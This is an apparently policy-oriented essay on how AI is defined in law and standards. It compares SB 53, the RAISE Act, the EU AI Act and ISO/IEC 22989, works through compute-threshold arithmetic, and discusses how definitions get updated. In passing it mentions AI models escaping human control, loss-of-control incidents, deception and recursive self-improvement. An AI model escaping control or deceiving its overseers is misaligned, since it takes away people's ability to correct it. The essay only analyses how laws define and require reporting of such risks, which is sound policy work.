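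NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers only attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Government, academic and industry researchers wrote it from the research literature, and NIST published it in January 2024 after public comment and revised it in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they happen. The deployment stage begins when a trained model is working on new data, so the Californian company's assistant enters it on day 10, when staff start using it, rather than when the public gets access.

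EU and US officials also published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023, drawn from sources on both sides, and issued a second edition in April 2024 after consulting outside experts. The list has no legal force, and the ministers on the council that produced it did not meet again before the US administration changed in January 2025.

The glossary in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a narrower purpose, since it applies only to the code. It does not define alignment, as the dispute over alignment audits showed. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. Developers can use the voluntary code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

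The table compares the ISO vocabulary with the definitions in two laws. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions as SB 53.

| Word | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU AI Act, Article 3 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | No entry of its own. The text describes a stage in which someone installs, releases or configures a system for operation. | Missing. The Act defines "deployer", "placing on the market" and "putting into service". | Defined as giving a third party access, except mainly for development or evaluation. |
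| Safety | Defined as the expectation that a system won't endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions. | Missing. The Act defines "safety component". | Missing. The law defines "critical safety incident". |
| Alignment | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Reward | No entry of its own. The text uses the word to explain reinforcement learning. | Missing | Missing |
| Evaluation | No entry of its own. "Evaluation data" means data for testing a final model. | Missing. The Act defines "testing data" and "conformity assessment". | Missing, although two other definitions use the word. |

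A missing definition matters only if something depends on the word. No duty in SB 53 depends on "reward", so leaving it undefined does no harm. But in AGORA's copy of the law, "evaluation" limits the definitions of both "deploy" and "critical safety incident", so its meaning can affect when a developer publishes a transparency report and whether it reports a deception. The legislature defined "property" but left the meaning of "evaluation" to the companies, although defining it would have been more useful.

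### Definition by number

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the Institute for Law and AI, explains that a statutory definition may limit a word's ordinary meaning, extend it, exclude part of it, or do several of these. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access for evaluators. "Frontier model" has little ordinary meaning, so the legislature defined it numerically, as a general model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

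Engineers can estimate the total before they start. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's weights and each token, or piece of text, in its training data. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just below the threshold. SB 53 also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a further 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model. If the company planned that work from the start, it would count as a frontier developer as soon as it began training, because the definition includes anyone who intends to use that much computing power.

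The unit "FLOPs" also has two meanings. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, expands it as floating-point operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, but the laws set their thresholds in total operations. A cluster of computers performing 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations per second, the law would cover nobody, because a company would need 2.5 million such clusters to reach it.

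The number leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including better data, more efficient training methods, and the computing power a model uses when answering. That computing power can greatly affect a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether to count the computing power a larger model uses to generate training examples for a smaller one. An earlier version of New York's law did cover some smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. CSIS points out that naming only one technique would have left out equally dangerous small models built with another.

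The definitions are also hard to apply when a company adapts a model that someone else trained. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends another 10²⁴ adapting it. The adapted model is probably a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and this company has used only a hundredth of that amount. A company that isn't a frontier developer could therefore sell a frontier model.

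### How the number ages

LawAI cites the 1990s US export controls on "high-performance computers" as a warning. The first threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

A training threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, while better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level. After three years, a model at the 10²⁶ threshold would have used a 64th of the largest model's computing power, so it might no longer be near the frontier. But a developer could match the abilities of the original 10²⁶ model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Raising the threshold would fix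 the first problem but make the second worse.

The number of operations is also hard for outsiders to check, because developers seldom publish it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that California's threshold would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but this doesn't follow, because Epoch's list depends on estimates. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, and a lack of information about the model is a more likely reason than its size.

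The EU set a lower and more flexible threshold than California. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model or change the threshold. The developer of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have the heaviest duties under EU law, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law.

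Despite these faults, the threshold has an advantage over tests of ability because a company can calculate its computing budget before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. It works reasonably well for deciding which companies should look for danger and report what they find, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are dangerous.

### Who can change the definition

California's legislature considered faster ways to update the number. The vetoed 2024 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, provided for a state agency to replace its thresholds by regulation and adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation every year. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law omitted that power.

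California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The statute makes this a duty, although Gluck's chart describes it as something the department "may" do. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department's web page about the process, invited anyone to submit views on the three definitions before 1 June 2026. The department reports to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change them. If legislators acted on the first report in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028.

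The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These aims conflict. The computing threshold is simple and companies can apply it before training, but outsiders can't check it. Researchers can test a public model's abilities, but only after the developer has trained it. A large developer must also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for a listed company, but it has little to do with danger. The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purposes.

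Gluck contrasts California's procedure with New York's rulemaking power, which belongs to the Department of Financial Services. The department may not be able to replace the law's figure of 10²⁶, though, because the power to implement a law doesn't normally include the power to change a number in it.

California can adopt federal rules on incident reporting without a new statute. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document, and breaking it becomes a violation of California law. This could spare companies from reporting under two definitions of an incident. It could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable for a company that opts in.

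### The definition that failed first

The yearly review covers who must obey SB 53 but not what they must report, and the reporting definition was the first to cause problems. The existing definition of "critical safety incident" can miss an intrusion that injures nobody. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider a new definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them recent ones that large developers had disclosed. Governor Newsom signed the order on 18 September, less than a year after signing SB 53.

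*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Under them, the state would also set baseline standards, instead of the companies. If those standards specified how many trials a test needs, an auditor would have a basis for rejecting a test with 300 trials.

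The recommendations are not yet law, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The episode suggests that California should review its reporting definitions every year too. An outdated threshold covers the wrong companies, but an outdated incident definition also deprives the state of information it needs to notice the problem.

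### When shared definitions work

Driverless cars are a fairly successful example. In 2014, the engineering association SAE published a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The American road safety agency had its own scale, which stopped at level 4, so "level 4" could mean different things to an engineer and a federal official. The agency resolved this by adopting SAE's levels in 2016. California's rules for autonomous vehicles also use SAE's levels and apply from level 3 upwards.

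The scale later helped settle whether Tesla needed a permit to test its "Full Self-Driving" software. Tesla told California officials that the software was a level 2 system, which requires a driver to supervise it, so the rules did not apply. The shared definition resolved the question for specialists, but it did not correct the public's impression, because customers saw the product's name and not its level. In December 2025, the state's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading.

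The best example of a legislated definition in AI law is "catastrophic risk". Under SB 53, the harm must reach a set scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the incident must involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Gluck found that New York adopted an identical definition. The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

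Under the earlier New York version, an accident that might seriously injure 70 people would have been too small to count, while California would have included it. A developer that operates in both states can now assess the same risk once. CSIS also found the figure of 50 in Illinois's law and a Massachusetts bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws. Legislators probably copied a tested compromise partly to avoid arguing with the same companies again.

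The computing threshold has spread in much the same way. CSIS traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it has remained in use after the order ended. But copying a definition also spreads its faults. California and New York both exclude most loss-of-control incidents that injure nobody, and both may now have to fix the same sentence.

The shared meaning of "catastrophic risk" could also change. Hashim and colleagues report that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The bill would set a federal minimum. If it passed and California and New York kept their current definition, a risk could count as catastrophic under federal law but not under state law.

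### Delay, cost and disputed words

Standards share some of the statutes' weaknesses. A vocabulary that takes four years to write will usually describe the previous generation of technology. ISO/IEC 22989 appeared four months before ChatGPT, and ISO and IEC later began an amendment on generative AI.

Cost is another obstacle. ISO lets anyone read the definitions in its standards online, but it usually charges for the requirements that use them. A patient group might look up "safety" for free but have to pay to learn what a manufacturer must do about it. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had an overriding interest in seeing four harmonised standards on toy safety, because they formed part of EU law. The same reasoning would apply to harmonised standards for AI. Standards bodies reasonably worry about losing sales, which help fund their work, but people should be able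 to read rules that determine whether a product is lawful.

A committee may also leave a word undefined because its members disagree about it, which can be sensible. Gekker and colleagues warn in their July 2026 agenda for AI security that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in thinking. If a committee had defined alignment in 2022 as following instructions, regulators might now be treating an obedient model as an aligned one. But if committees wait, legislators may use the word anyway, as they did in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, and leave a court to define it.

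### What remains unsettled

LawAI's review counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. If every term has at least one definition, at least 37 have only one. Much of the confusion therefore comes from having too many names for similar things. LawAI observes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, although a small image generator is generative AI but not frontier AI. The count depends on the sources LawAI chose and does not measure how often people misunderstand each other. It also mostly leaves out terms for desirable AI, such as "aligned AI" and "trustworthy AI", which are among the most disputed.

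Legislators have good reason to define technical terms because courts may otherwise fall back on a word's ordinary meaning, as in *Nix v. Hedden*. But LawAI warns that a bad definition can do lasting damage. If the defined feature is no longer a good indicator of the danger that worried legislators, companies may comply fully with a law that no longer serves its purpose.

Gekker and colleagues show that the existing glossaries have not solved the problem. The experts they consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security, but did not place it among the ten most important. This seems reasonable, since a taxonomy is useful and inexpensive but won't stop an attacker. Their examples of unsettled terms include "AI security", "alignment", "trustworthiness" and "control". "Control" can mean the general problem of steering AI or a particular set of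 safeguards for artificial general intelligence.

They recommend a regularly updated glossary that shows competing definitions side by side, and surveys of how researchers and policymakers use words. They also want researchers to test whether proposed definitions improve people's understanding. Such tests deserve more attention. Before a ministry adopts a definition of "deployment", it could describe the Californian company's day 10, day 60 and day 180 to 50 engineers and 50 lawyers and ask when deployment began. If the two groups still disagreed after reading the definition, the definition would need more work.

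"Recursive self-improvement" would be a good term to test now, because California may soon regulate it. The Governor of California describes a model that can design its own successor "without human input". Ziosi uses the term for the full automation of AI research and development, and Hashim and colleagues use it for AI that can autonomously train a more powerful successor. A model that designs its successor alone, without making it more capable, would fit the governor's description but not Hashim and colleagues'. If a model does 99% of the work and an engineer approves each training run, it arguably fits none of the three descriptions.

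The recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. If the statute used the governor's wording, a company might avoid the cap by keeping one engineer to approve the model's plans. Legislators could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research, a proposal Hashim and colleagues mention. That share would be easier to measure than human input, though the legislature would first have to define research.
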